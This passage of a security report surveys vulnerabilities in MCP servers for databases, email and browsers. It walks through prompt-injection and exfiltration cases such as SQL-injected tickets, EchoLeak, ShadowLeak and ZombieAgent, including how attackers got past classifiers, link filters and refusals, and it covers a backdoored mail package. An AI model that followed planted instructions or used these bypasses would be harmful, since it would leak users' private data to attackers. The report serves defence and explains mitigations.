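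Datadog also recommends a database account with few permissions, which would have prevented the deletion even with the faulty code. An attacker using such an account could still disrupt other users, because the server reused its database connections and settings changed in one tool call remained for the next. If the attacker set the time limit for queries to one millisecond, nearly every useful query on that connection would fail until the server discarded the connection. The repaired version closes the connection after each call.

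A researcher reported the transaction flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the first release. Datadog, unaware of that report, sent its own with a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, received the patch on 9 April and released it the same day. On 29 May, Anthropic fixed its source code and archived the server, but did not publish a fixed package. In August, people were still downloading the faulty package about 21,000 times a week.

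Other developers had made the same assumption about the library. Node.js Security describes a server from the database company Xata that also accepted several commands at once. Its maintainers removed the code from their repository instead of fixing it.

### How SQL injection can deliver a hidden instruction

The reference server for SQLite, a database that stores its data in a single file, had a more familiar fault. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that the server put unchecked input directly into SQL commands.

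Trend Micro's example is a support system that saves tickets through this server. The system screens pending tickets for planted instructions before an agent sees them. An attacker submits a ticket containing SQL that completes the intended entry and adds a second ticket with the status "open". The second ticket contains instructions for the agent and skips the screening because it is not pending. When a support engineer asks the agent to process the open tickets, the agent emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

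The attacker needs the SQL injection only to get past the screening. If the company did not screen its tickets, the attacker could put the instructions in an ordinary ticket, as in the Supabase demonstration.

The proper fix is a parameterised query. Trend Micro's suggested patch uses one and also rejects any command containing a semicolon. Rejecting semicolons alone would not be enough, because a single `INSERT` command can add several rows without them. It would also block many harmless commands, since programmers often end a command with a semicolon.

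Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025, after Anthropic had archived the server. Anthropic replied that the code was a demonstration and the report was out of scope, and it planned no patch. Trend Micro counted more than 5,000 copies of the repository and suggests that thousands of agents may contain the vulnerable code. The number could be lower, because the repository also contained other servers and many people who copied it may never have run the SQLite server.

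The same type of fault kept appearing in new projects. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) describes one disclosed in April in an unrelated SQLite server. The developer had fixed the source code but had not yet released a new version.

### Akamai's review of official servers

These problems also occurred outside archived code and small projects. Researchers at Akamai, a web infrastructure and security company, used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers. In 2026 they published vulnerabilities in three that connect to databases.

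Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data. Its MCP server checked each user's identity, assigned one of four clearance levels and examined queries before running them. The query tool also accepted a database name, which the server did not check. The server put this name in front of the query to form the final command, so an attacker could supply a complete SQL command instead of a name. The query check did not prevent this because it looked only at the beginning of the text.

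Prepared statements do not fully fix this kind of fault, because databases generally do not accept a table or database name as a separate value. The server has to check the name against a list of permitted names, as Trend Micro recommends for table names.

Apache Pinot is a database for data that changes constantly, such as records of users' activity. The company StarTree's MCP server for Pinot let anyone who could reach it over the network call its tools without logging in. The server checked that a query began with `SELECT`, but did not restrict which tables the query could read.

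The CVE for Pinot received the maximum severity score of 10.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to the missing login and the open network connection, not to the weak query check. An attacker could call every tool the server offered without an account or any action by a user. Akamai warns that this could lead to a full takeover of the database. A takeover would be hard with read access alone, but the exposed tools could also create schemas, which define how data is organized.

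Akamai lists Pinot versions up to 1.1.0 as affected, whereas OSV lists those up to 3.0.1. The difference probably comes from the login option that StarTree added in October 2025, which was off by default. Updating the server without changing its settings therefore left it open. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026), version 3.1.0 accepts connections only from its own machine by default and refuses wider access unless the login is on. It also analyses each query to confirm it is a single read-only command.

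Alibaba RDS runs databases on Alibaba's cloud. One component of its MCP server helps a model find relevant tables by searching descriptions of their structure. This component also accepted network requests without a login, so a stranger could retrieve table names and other details of the database's design, though not the records themselves. These details would help an attacker write a more precise query or planted instruction.

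| Server | CVE number | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | CVE-2025-66335 | Patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai's report |
| Apache Pinot | CVE-2026-49257 | Optional login in October 2025, safer defaults on 25 May 2026 |
| Alibaba RDS | CVE-2026-9680 | Decision on 25 November 2025 not to fix it, eight days after Akamai's report |

Alibaba classified the issue as "not applicable", and Akamai referred it to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities. All versions remain affected. Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem but does not report how many of the others passed its review, so its results do not give a failure rate for official servers.

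### Why checking the first word fails

The following harmless example contains two commands:

```sql
SELECT 'first command'; SELECT 'second command';
```

A check that the text starts with `SELECT` examines only the first command but accepts the whole text. Here both commands return a short phrase, but the second could be one that changes data. It would run only if the database and the library that connects to it accept several commands at once.

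Blocking semicolons would not be enough, because a single `SELECT` can still read a private table or call a function with side effects. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a database server from ExecuteAutomation whose check of each query's first word let through both multiple commands and functions with side effects. The check also rejects some legitimate read-only queries, such as those that begin with `WITH`, a keyword that names an intermediate result.

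Some developers instead keep a list of forbidden commands and functions. AWS Labs did this in its PostgreSQL server, but HOL reports that the list omitted `set_config`, a function that changes a connection's settings. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) explains that an attacker could change data despite the read-only restriction by placing crafted SQL in content that a legitimate user's agent processed. The attacker did not need an account on the server.

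The same server had a more serious flaw: its read-only mode failed to block a PostgreSQL command that passes data to a program on the database's own machine. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), an attacker could use it to run operating system commands. The attack worked only if a company managed its own PostgreSQL installation and connected the agent under a role allowed to run such programs. Version 1.1.7, released in June 2026, fixed both flaws before AWS announced them in September.

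A parser, which analyses the structure of a command, can avoid many of these mistakes but still needs correct rules about what to allow. The news site Forkast reported in September 2026 that attackers could get around the restricted mode of another server, Postgres MCP Pro, with functions that read files on the database's machine. A query using these functions looks like a permitted read, but it reads from files instead of the database's tables.

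*MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) summarizes tests by the security researcher Maximilian Hildebrand, who found ways around read-only restrictions in 14 servers, including MariaDB's official one. The causes were incomplete lists of forbidden commands, poor handling of multiple or nested commands, and tool arguments joined directly to SQL. This is a second-hand account by the founder of a company that sells database software, but the causes match those in the other reports.

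All these checks rely on predicting what the database will do with a command. Database permissions are more reliable because PostgreSQL applies them when the command runs, however the attacker has written it. AWS recommends a role with only the necessary permissions as the strongest control, and the MCP server's own checks as an additional layer.

Developers can also avoid giving the agent a tool that runs arbitrary SQL. Microsoft (2026) describes a server that offers only the tables and operations an administrator has listed for each role. The configuration still matters, since Microsoft's simplified example lets anonymous users perform every operation on a customer table. This approach limits what an analyst can ask, and Datadog notes that agents often need more open-ended tools.

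### Database role, production data, network exposure and write access

The damage a planted instruction can do depends most on the database role. In the General Analysis case, a role that could read the two ticket tables but not the token table would have prevented the leak, even if it could also write replies. An administrator's role allows more damage. AWS warns that PostgreSQL superusers bypass row-level security, can read stored credentials and can end other users' sessions.

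Pomerium, which sells a gateway that controls agents' access to tools, recommends placing one between the agent and the database to block forbidden queries. A gateway can also record calls in one place. But it has to interpret the SQL to decide which tables a query will read, so it can fail in the same ways as the servers' own checks. A restricted database role protects the tokens without requiring a gateway to interpret the SQL.

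When one database holds several customers' records, row-level security can limit each session to one customer if the server tells the database which customer it is serving. Vivek advises taking that identity from the user's login, not from a tool argument that a planted instruction could change. The identity setting should also expire at the end of each transaction. Otherwise, if customers share a pool of connections, the next request may use the previous customer's identity and return that customer's records. Asana's server similarly mixed customers' data without an attack.

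A separate development database limits the damage only if it does not contain a full copy of production data. Many useful tasks, such as answering a customer or analysing this week's sales, also require real records. For these tasks, a company can give the agent a database view that omits the sensitive columns. This reduces what an attacker can steal while leaving the agent enough information to work with.

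If a server is exposed to the network, an attacker may be able to call it directly without going through the agent, as the unprotected Pinot server showed. A server that accepts calls only from a program on the same computer is much harder to attack directly, but it still needs correct query checks and a restricted role, because an attacker can plant instructions in a ticket and reach the server through the agent.

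Write access lets an attacker alter or delete records as well as steal them. It can also spread a prompt injection, since the agent may save the attacker's instructions in a record that another agent later reads. If an agent has to write, the company can restrict it to adding rows to a drafts table and have a person review each draft before the application shows it to customers.

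## Email servers: a malicious package and untrusted mail

An attacker needs only an email address to put text in a mailbox, whereas putting text in a company's database requires finding a form that feeds it. Willison gives the hypothetical example of a message that asks his assistant to forward his password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete them from the inbox. A single server that can read and send mail supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta: the stranger's message is the untrusted content, the reset emails are the private data, and forwarding is the means of sending that data out.

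Mail can also leak without any hostile message, because a server's publisher can include code that leaks it. Researchers found a server with such code in September 2025.

### How a mailbox opens other accounts

Most online services let people who have forgotten a password request a link by email, and whoever opens the link can choose a new password. An attacker can request the link in the victim's name, so the mailbox doesn't have to contain anything valuable beforehand:

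1. The attacker emails the victim a message with instructions for an agent.
2. The attacker asks an online service to reset the victim's password, and the service emails the victim a link.
3. The victim asks the agent to deal with new mail. The agent reads both messages, forwards the link and deletes the original.
4. The attacker opens the link and takes over the account.

Reset links often expire within hours, so this attack would work best against an agent that checks mail on its own. Deleting the original email removes the only warning the victim would have had.

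In a Hacker News exchange with shakna, Willison (username simonw) said he had seen only unofficial MCP servers for services like Gmail. He had assumed that email companies were holding back official ones because of this risk. On 1 May 2026, Google opened an MCP server for its Workspace products to public preview, according to Google Workspace's *New* (2026).

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send automated email such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had published the code for a Postmark MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 somebody copied that code and uploaded it to npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, under the same name, postmark-mcp.

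Koi, a security company, reported that the first fifteen versions of the package worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put an outside address in the Bcc (blind copy) field of outgoing messages, so that address received the whole message without the other recipients seeing it. Koi called this the first malicious MCP server in real use, which probably means the first that anyone noticed.

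The server could send email, but its published code has no tool for reading a mailbox, although Witts (2025), in *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*, describes the genuine tool as needing mailbox access. Outgoing mail can be just as sensitive. If a company used the server to send a customer a reset link, the owner of the outside address received the link at the same time.

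Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* prints the full code of version 1.0.18, which has one tool for sending ordinary messages and another for sending messages built from a template. Only the first contains the extra line. Companies often send password resets and invoices from templates, so some of the most sensitive mail may not have been copied. Koi's statement that the server copied every email is too broad, at least for that version.

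### Why neither the user nor the model could see it

The tool's schema had fields for the recipient, subject, body, sender and attachments, among others, but none for a blind copy. The model filled in those fields correctly, so a host that asked for approval would have shown the user the right recipient and text. After any approval, the server built the message, added the outside address and passed the result to Postmark. It then returned a confirmation to the model that the email had been sent, with a message number, the recipient and the subject.

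Koi blames AI assistants for sending such mail without question. This criticism is a little unfair, since the model never received an instruction to copy anyone, and a far more cautious model would have made the same tool call. Scanners that check for hostile tool descriptions would also have missed the backdoor, because the descriptions had not changed. Snyk acknowledges that the attack relied on a backdoor in the code and not on manipulating the model, though it recommends its own scanner as a precaution.

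The outside address was visible in the package's source code and in the records of sent mail, but few people read the source of an update. The version number was little help either, because release 1.0.18 reported its version to hosts as 1.0.0.

The publisher could have done more damage, because the server also held the access token for the company's Postmark account. The published code doesn't send the token anywhere, but the next update could have done so.

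### How many emails leaked

Nobody outside the receiving mailbox knows. Koi started from about 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% of these were in active use, and treated each as one organization, which gives 300. It then guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

300 × 10 = 3,000 and 300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

Witts repeats the range without "a day", as if it were the total. Koi's arithmetic only makes sense as a daily rate.

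The reported download figures are compatible. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads, and dates the upload to 15 September and version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Snyk found that the package was gone by 25 September. It was available for about ten days, so 1,500 downloads in a week and 1,643 overall can both be right. Digitpatrox also reports that the malicious version was online for a week and had around 1,500 downloads.

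These dates conflict with Koi's account that people trusted the tool for months before it became malicious. The fifteen harmless versions appeared within about two days. The total of 1,643 downloads includes those versions, and registry counts generally include automated downloads by mirrors and scanners. The estimate of 300 organizations is therefore more likely too high than too low. At Koi's daily rate, eight days would come to between 24,000 and 120,000 emails, but only if all 300 organizations had installed the malicious version on the first day.

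### Did the publisher do it?

Koi attributes the added line to the package's developer, whom it describes as an engineer with a real name and a history of legitimate projects. The receiving domain appeared to be another of the developer's projects. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer did not reply, and the package disappeared from npm. Witts describes the incident as impersonation, not a hack.

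Snyk did not know at first whether the attack was connected to ActiveCampaign's GitHub repository or had compromised it, and the repository went offline around the time Snyk was writing. Postmark later clarified that it had published no MCP server on npm before the incident, had no involvement with the package, and had found its own services unaffected. It blames "a malicious actor" without naming anyone. Someone who had stolen the developer's npm account could in principle have done all this, but there is no public evidence of that, and the link to the receiving domain makes the publisher the more likely culprit.

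Postmark advises users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials that were sent by email. Snyk also advises replacing the Postmark token. Users have to remove the package from each machine because, as SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* points out, installed copies kept leaking email after the package left npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) lists the package under an identifier for malicious software. The package has no CVE number, according to Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025).

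### EchoLeak: a leak from an assistant that could not send mail

The best-documented attacks through incoming mail targeted assistants with built-in mailbox access rather than MCP servers. They are relevant to MCP mail servers, which also pass the text of incoming mail to the same kind of model.

The first involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In February 2024, researchers found that a phishing email could make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. *Trust No AI*, a 2024 paper on prompt injection, reports that the user still had to click the link and that Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

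EchoLeak removed the click. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how researchers at Aim Security got past one safeguard after another:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the email read like ordinary office mail.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it recognized only one of the ways to write a link. The researchers used another.
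- They put the secret in the address of an image, as in Zenity's attack on ChatGPT's Google Drive connector, so nobody had to click.
- The page could load images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any other address on request, and so passed the secret on to the attacker.

The email also included an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not cite it. To make sure Copilot would retrieve the email, the researchers made it long, with sections on many office topics, and repeated the instructions under each heading. "Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open anything, but the victim still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

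*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that Copilot could not send email on its own, which is why the researchers needed the image. Removing the send tool may therefore not be enough to prevent a leak. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft told Aim that no customers had been affected, and GCVE (2025) records no exploitation.

Ravia says the core problem is that an outsider's email can direct the model to internal data, and calls this an "LLM scope violation". Reddy and Gujral's recommendations include separating outside text from trusted text and controlling access based on where content came from. Marking outside text has the same weakness as Supabase's wrapped query results. Excluding outsiders' mail when the model answers questions about internal documents would be a stronger protection, but the answers would be less complete.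 Microsoft reportedly added a similar option.

### ShadowLeak and the repair that did not hold

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report. The user had connected Gmail and allowed web browsing. The attacker's email looked like a note about a restructuring but contained instructions, which could be hidden in tiny or white text. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message and requested a web page with both in its URL.

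In Radware's early attempts, the agent refused a plain request to send personal data out, and refused again when the email presented this as the user's wish. When the email named the browsing tool and told the agent to retry, some requests went through, but often without the data. The attack finally worked when the email told the agent to encode the data first, supposedly for security. Radware reports a 100% success rate after that, but not the number of tests.

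The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network and computers would not have seen it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares ShadowLeak with EchoLeak and observes that every component can look legitimate on its own, as each call did in the attack on GitHub's server.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. ChatGPT could then open a web address only exactly as it had received it. Radware got around this restriction within weeks. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the new email supplied a separate address for each letter and digit. The agent spelled out the secret by opening these addresses in order, without changing any of them.

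Radware also had the agent collect other people's addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send them the same email. OpenAI fixed this version on 16 December 2025. It restricted which links from emails the agent may open, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. If an MCP server has a send tool, an attacker wouldn't need these workarounds, because the agent could email the secret directly and send the attack to the user's contacts itself.

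### Mail servers for agents in 2026

AgenticMail gives agents their own email addresses and includes MCP tools. One of its inboxes woke a coding agent when mail arrived. GitLab's June advisory *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* (2026) explains that any outside email to this inbox resumed the operator's Claude Code session with permission prompts switched off. The sender's name, the subject and a preview of the message went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands, edit files and fetch web pages as the operator.

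EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both depended on a user asking a question. Here the email itself started the agent, as an issue could start a GitHub workflow. The part of the program that handled the operator's replies checked who had sent them, but the developers left this check out for emails that started the agent, where it mattered more. NVD's *CVE-2026-57495 Detail* lists the fixed versions of four packages, including 0.9.43 of the core package. Even with the check, a sender's address is weak proof of identity unless the mail system also verifies that the message came from that address.

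The community server mcp-google-workspace had a more conventional flaw. Its Gmail tool did not limit where it saved attachments, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-10277*. This resembles the Confluence attachment flaw in mcp-atlassian, except that a stranger can deliver the file by email. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10277* (2026) reports a public exploit and a patch.

### Which remedy stops which attack

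The usual remedies for mail servers each address one of the two threats, and mostly do little about the other.

| Remedy | Instructions in incoming mail | Malicious server package |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-only tools | Stops unreviewed sending, but not leaks through a browser or an image | Little help if the server's token also permits sending |
| Recipient allowlist | Stops mail to the attacker, unless the agent may answer anyone who writes | Works only if something other than the server enforces it |
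| Separate read and send permissions | Stops leaks by mail if no text passes from the reading agent to the sending one | Limits the theft to the mail that the server handles |
| Pinned package version | No effect | Stops a later malicious update, but not a package that is malicious when first installed |

With draft-only tools, the agent writes a message and a person sends it. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* documents such a tool for Gmail, which returns only the draft's identifier. A draft tool ensures this separation only if the server has no tools that send mail. Glama lists a community server that has a draft tool, a tool that sends drafts and another that sends mail directly, so a planted instruction could still lead the agent to send a message. Drag, which sells a competing server, claims in *Gmail MCP Server* that most community servers can send on their own, while Google's asks for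 narrower permissions.

The person also has to read the draft carefully. Glama's *gmail_drafts_create* describes a tool with an optional Bcc field, where an injected instruction could put the attacker's address. Gmail's ordinary permission for creating drafts also covers sending them, so only the server's choice of tools limits it to drafting, and a dishonest server could ignore that limit.

An allowlist names the addresses that mail may be sent to. It suits an agent that writes only to colleagues, but a support agent has to answer strangers, and the attacker can be one of them. Where the list is checked matters as much as what is on it. A host that checked each call against an allowlist would have approved the postmark-mcp messages, because the extra address was not in the call. The mail provider would have stopped them if it had checked every recipient, including blind copies.

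Separating permissions means giving one agent access to the inbox and another the ability to send. If the first agent passes a summary to the second, the summary can contain an attacker's instructions, so it should go through a person or a fixed form first. Separation would not have prevented the postmark-mcp leak, since that server already handled only outgoing mail, but that limit did keep received mail out of the publisher's reach.

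Pinning means installing one exact version of a package and ignoring newer ones. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have been safe, but a user who first installed the package on 20 September and pinned the newest version would have pinned the backdoored one. Pinning also delays security fixes, such as those for the reference filesystem server. Waiting briefly before adopting any new release is a reasonable compromise, and two weeks would have been enough here. Published servers can change in this way on any registry, so users should also find the package through the provider's own documentation. Anyone who had looked there for postmark-mcp would have found no npm package.

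### Sending rights, the owner of the mailbox and recoverable accounts

A read-only mail server is much safer than one that can send, but if the same session includes a browser, an attacker can still use it to leak mail, as in ShadowLeak. Permission to delete mail makes an attack harder to notice, and permission to change mail settings can make it last, because a forwarding rule keeps working after the conversation ends.

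The risk can depend more on whose mailbox the server opens than on which tools it offers. An administrator's inbox may receive password reset links for the company's domain name, cloud account and payroll, so one stolen message could expose every employee. A shared support address holds fewer such links but gets far more mail from strangers. A new address created only for the agent has no old mail or linked accounts, so it is the safest choice for tasks that don't need the user's own correspondence.

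For a personal mailbox, the damage depends largely on how many other accounts the owner can recover through it. An authenticator app or hardware key adds protection if the service still requires it after a password reset, but a login code sent by email does not, because the agent can read it along with the reset link. Users can also set the recovery address for their most important accounts to a mailbox that no agent can open.

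## Browser automation servers: hostile pages and logged-in sessions

An agent with a browser can reach a mailbox through its webmail page, without an email MCP server. It may also find the user's bank, work and shopping accounts open in other tabs. An email MCP server uses one access token for one service, whereas a browser server can act on every site where the browser is logged in.

Microsoft publishes Playwright MCP, and Google publishes Chrome DevTools MCP. Like the archived reference server for Puppeteer, both let a model operate a real browser. Google presents its server as a debugging aid for coding agents, but the same tools can fill in an order form.

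### How an agent operates a browser

A language model needs the page in a form it can read. *Playwright MCP*, a copy of the official README, describes "structured accessibility snapshots". These are text outlines of a page's headings, links, buttons and form fields, based on the information that browsers prepare for screen readers. A server can also send a screenshot to a model that accepts images. The agent then works in a loop:

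1. It calls a tool to open an address.
2. The server loads the page in the browser and returns the outline or screenshot.
3. The model chooses an element and calls a tool to click it or type into it.
4. The browser carries out the action, and the agent requests the page again to see what changed.

The tool list in Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* goes further, with tools for uploading a file, running a script inside the page and reading the page's network requests.

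Neither form of the page separates the site owner's text from text written by others. A product page may contain customer reviews and another company's advertisement, and the model receives it all together. The outline can also contain text the user never sees, because web developers can give a button a label meant only for screen readers.

### Any page can attack, and any address can leak

An attacker can target browser agents by publishing a page and waiting for agents to find it, or by leaving a comment on a site agents already visit, whereas the other server types require a particular way in, such as a public issue page or the victim's email address. Anthropic says that advertisements and scripts that a page loads from elsewhere may also carry hostile instructions, and that an attacker can misuse many of a browser agent's actions, including filling in forms and downloading files.

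The agent's authority comes from cookies. When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a small piece of data called a cookie, which the browser sends back with every later request to that site. The site treats any request with the cookie as the user's own. A cookie's access is usually not limited to part of an account. A GitHub token can cover a single repository, but a browser logged in to GitHub can open every repository and most settings pages that the user can. Some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, but this helps only if the browser has not saved the password.

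An agent can leak data just by opening a URL, as in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT, so limiting it to viewing pages gives little protection. Once the browser is logged in to one valuable account, the server provides all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

### Why the wall between websites does not restrain an agent

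The same-origin policy in browsers stops one website from reading another's sensitive data, as Kumari explains in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port number (the number that identifies one service on a machine). If a user opens a bank's site in one tab and a forum in another, a script on the forum's page cannot read the bank's page.

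The same-origin policy restricts the code inside web pages, but users can still read their balance in one tab and type it into another, and so can an agent operating their browser. Suppose a forum post tells the agent to look up the user's bank balance and post it as a reply. The agent opens the bank in a new tab, and the browser sends the bank's cookie as usual. The agent reads the balance, returns to the forum and types it into the reply box. The policy doesn't prevent this because no script from the forum touched the bank's page. The balance moved between the sites through the model's context, which the browser doesn't control.

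Kumari's article shows how much work the same result takes without an agent. Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had combined flaws in Apple's Safari browser into an attack that bypassed the policy and could make requests to other sites as the logged-in user. Apple fixed the problem. A planted instruction doesn't need a browser flaw, so Apple or Google cannot stop this kind of attack with an ordinary browser update.

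A host could impose its own version of the policy by limiting each session to one website, much as Invariant Labs proposed one repository per session. The agent then couldn't compare prices across sites or copy an address from an email into a booking form. A looser rule would keep sites with valuable logins in one session and general browsing in another.

### CVE-2025-9611: a web page that calls the server's tools

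Playwright MCP also had a programming mistake that let a web page control the server directly. NVD's *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026), published on 7 January, describes it as a DNS rebinding flaw in versions before 0.0.40. DNS is the directory that translates a domain name into a numerical address. In a rebinding attack, the owner of a domain changes its entry so that the name points to the victim's own machine. The attack on Playwright works as follows:

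1. The user runs Playwright MCP as a small web service on their own computer. It accepts connections only from that computer.
2. In their everyday browser, the user visits a page on the attacker's domain. The page contains a script.
3. The attacker changes the domain's DNS entry to 127.0.0.1, an address that every computer uses for itself.
4. The script sends a request to its own domain. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the Playwright server on the user's computer.
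5. The same-origin policy allows the request, because the domain name and port number are the same as before. The script may also read the response.
6. The server does not check which website the request came from, and runs the tool that the script has called.

The page in the everyday browser can now operate the browser that Playwright controls. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) states that attackers gain access to all of the server's tools. A firewall that blocks outside connections does not help, because the connection starts on the user's own machine.

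The page calls the server directly rather than through a model, so a model's resistance to planted instructions gives no protection. The call also bypasses the host, which therefore cannot show an approval prompt, and the attack can work even when the user has no conversation open.

Only installations that ran the server over HTTP, the protocol that web pages use, were open to this attack. Miggo locates the missing check in the function that sets up HTTP connections. If the host runs the server as a private process instead, a web page cannot connect to it. Playwright's *Configuration* suggests using HTTP for machines without a display and for some code editors.

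The damage also depends on what the controlled browser can access. If it is logged in to a company's administration page, an attacker could read that page and press its buttons. VulnCheck's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server < 0.0.40 DNS Rebinding* credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh with discovering the flaw and, like GitLab, rates its severity as high. The CVE record, MITRE's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server < 0.0.40 DNS Rebinding*, listed a proof of concept on the day of publication but no exploitation by attackers.

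### What version 0.0.40 checks

A browser attaches lines called headers to its requests. The Host header names the site the request is meant for, and the Origin header names the site whose page sent it. In a rebinding attack, both contain the attacker's domain, even though the request arrives at the user's own machine. A genuine local request contains a local name instead, so checking either header would expose the attack. NVD describes the flaw as a missing check of the Origin header, while Miggo reports that the fix examines the Host header.

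The repaired server checks the Host header against a list of permitted names and refuses requests that don't match. According to the README copy on Hugging Face, the list by default contains only the name the server runs under. Users can extend the list or turn the check off, which would bring the flaw back.

The check stops web pages because a browser does not let a page's script set the Host header. Other programs can set it to any value, so a malicious program on the same computer could still call the tools, as could another device if the user has opened the server to the network. Playwright's documentation explains how to open the server this way for use in containers, but lists no option to require a login. The community Atlassian server mcp-atlassian had the same weakness in its network mode.

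### How often planted instructions succeed

Developers now publish success rates for attacks that have to deceive the model. These rates have fallen sharply since 2025, but they come from different tests and mean little without the number of attempts.

Late in 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded without added safeguards and 1.4% succeeded with the newest safeguards. These are shares of all attacks, so the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher.

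Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 were much more likely to succeed than single ones, according to February 2026 figures that VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model). When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a model's good result in coding is weak evidence that it is safe when browsing.

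Later models did far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April system card, reports one successful attack in 148 for browser tests of Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards. In July, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic ran these tests itself.

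The security company Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers agents in general, is the closest thing to an independent comparison. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for several developers' models.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, without safeguards | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
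| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser use, without safeguards | 0.68% (1 of 148) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, agents in general | 0.2% at 1 attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Gray Swan | 16.5% within 15 attempts |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 20.0% within 15 attempts |

The zero for Opus 5 is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the model is immune. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attacks aren't a random sample, because attackers keep using whatever works. Gray Swan's figures for the same model were above zero, and an attacker who can edit a web page every day can make many more than fifteen attempts.

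Many agents can also read the same web page. If 10,000 agents read a hostile page and its text works 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect about 20 successes without retrying on the same user. The actual number could be very different, because a benchmark's success rate is an average over many attacks, and a particular text may work almost always or never.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of a further model in November.

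Someone who connects Playwright MCP to a host of their choice may not get these rates. The model keeps its training, but the developer's additional safeguards may be part of its own browser product. The choice of model still matters a great deal. On Gray Swan's test, there was a tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both current models that summer.

### What the servers' documentation promises

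Neither company claims that its server can contain a misled agent. Playwright's documentation calls its site lists and file restrictions "convenience defenses to catch unintended access, not a security boundary", and adds that someone can deliberately bypass them. It advises users to rely on client permissions for real isolation. The copy on Mintlify applies the warning to the whole server.

The file restrictions are fairly recent. NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*, the release notes for a January 2026 version, announced that the browser would no longer open local files by default and that uploads would be limited to the user's workspace folders. Before that, the browser could serve as a simple filesystem server because it can display files from the disk. Users can turn off both limits.

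Playwright also lets the user store passwords in a separate file, and the server removes matching text from whatever it returns to the model. When the agent types a placeholder, the server enters the real password on the page. The documentation again calls this a convenience. It does not mention restricting a placeholder to a particular website, so a hostile page might obtain a password the model has never seen by getting the agent to type the placeholder there.

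Google warns that its server lets connected clients "inspect, debug, and modify any data in the browser", and tells users not to expose information they don't want to share with those clients. The server's network tools can return request headers, and the option to remove some sensitive headers is off by default. If a returned header contains a login cookie, the cookie enters the conversation, and an attacker who obtains it may be able to use the account from another computer.

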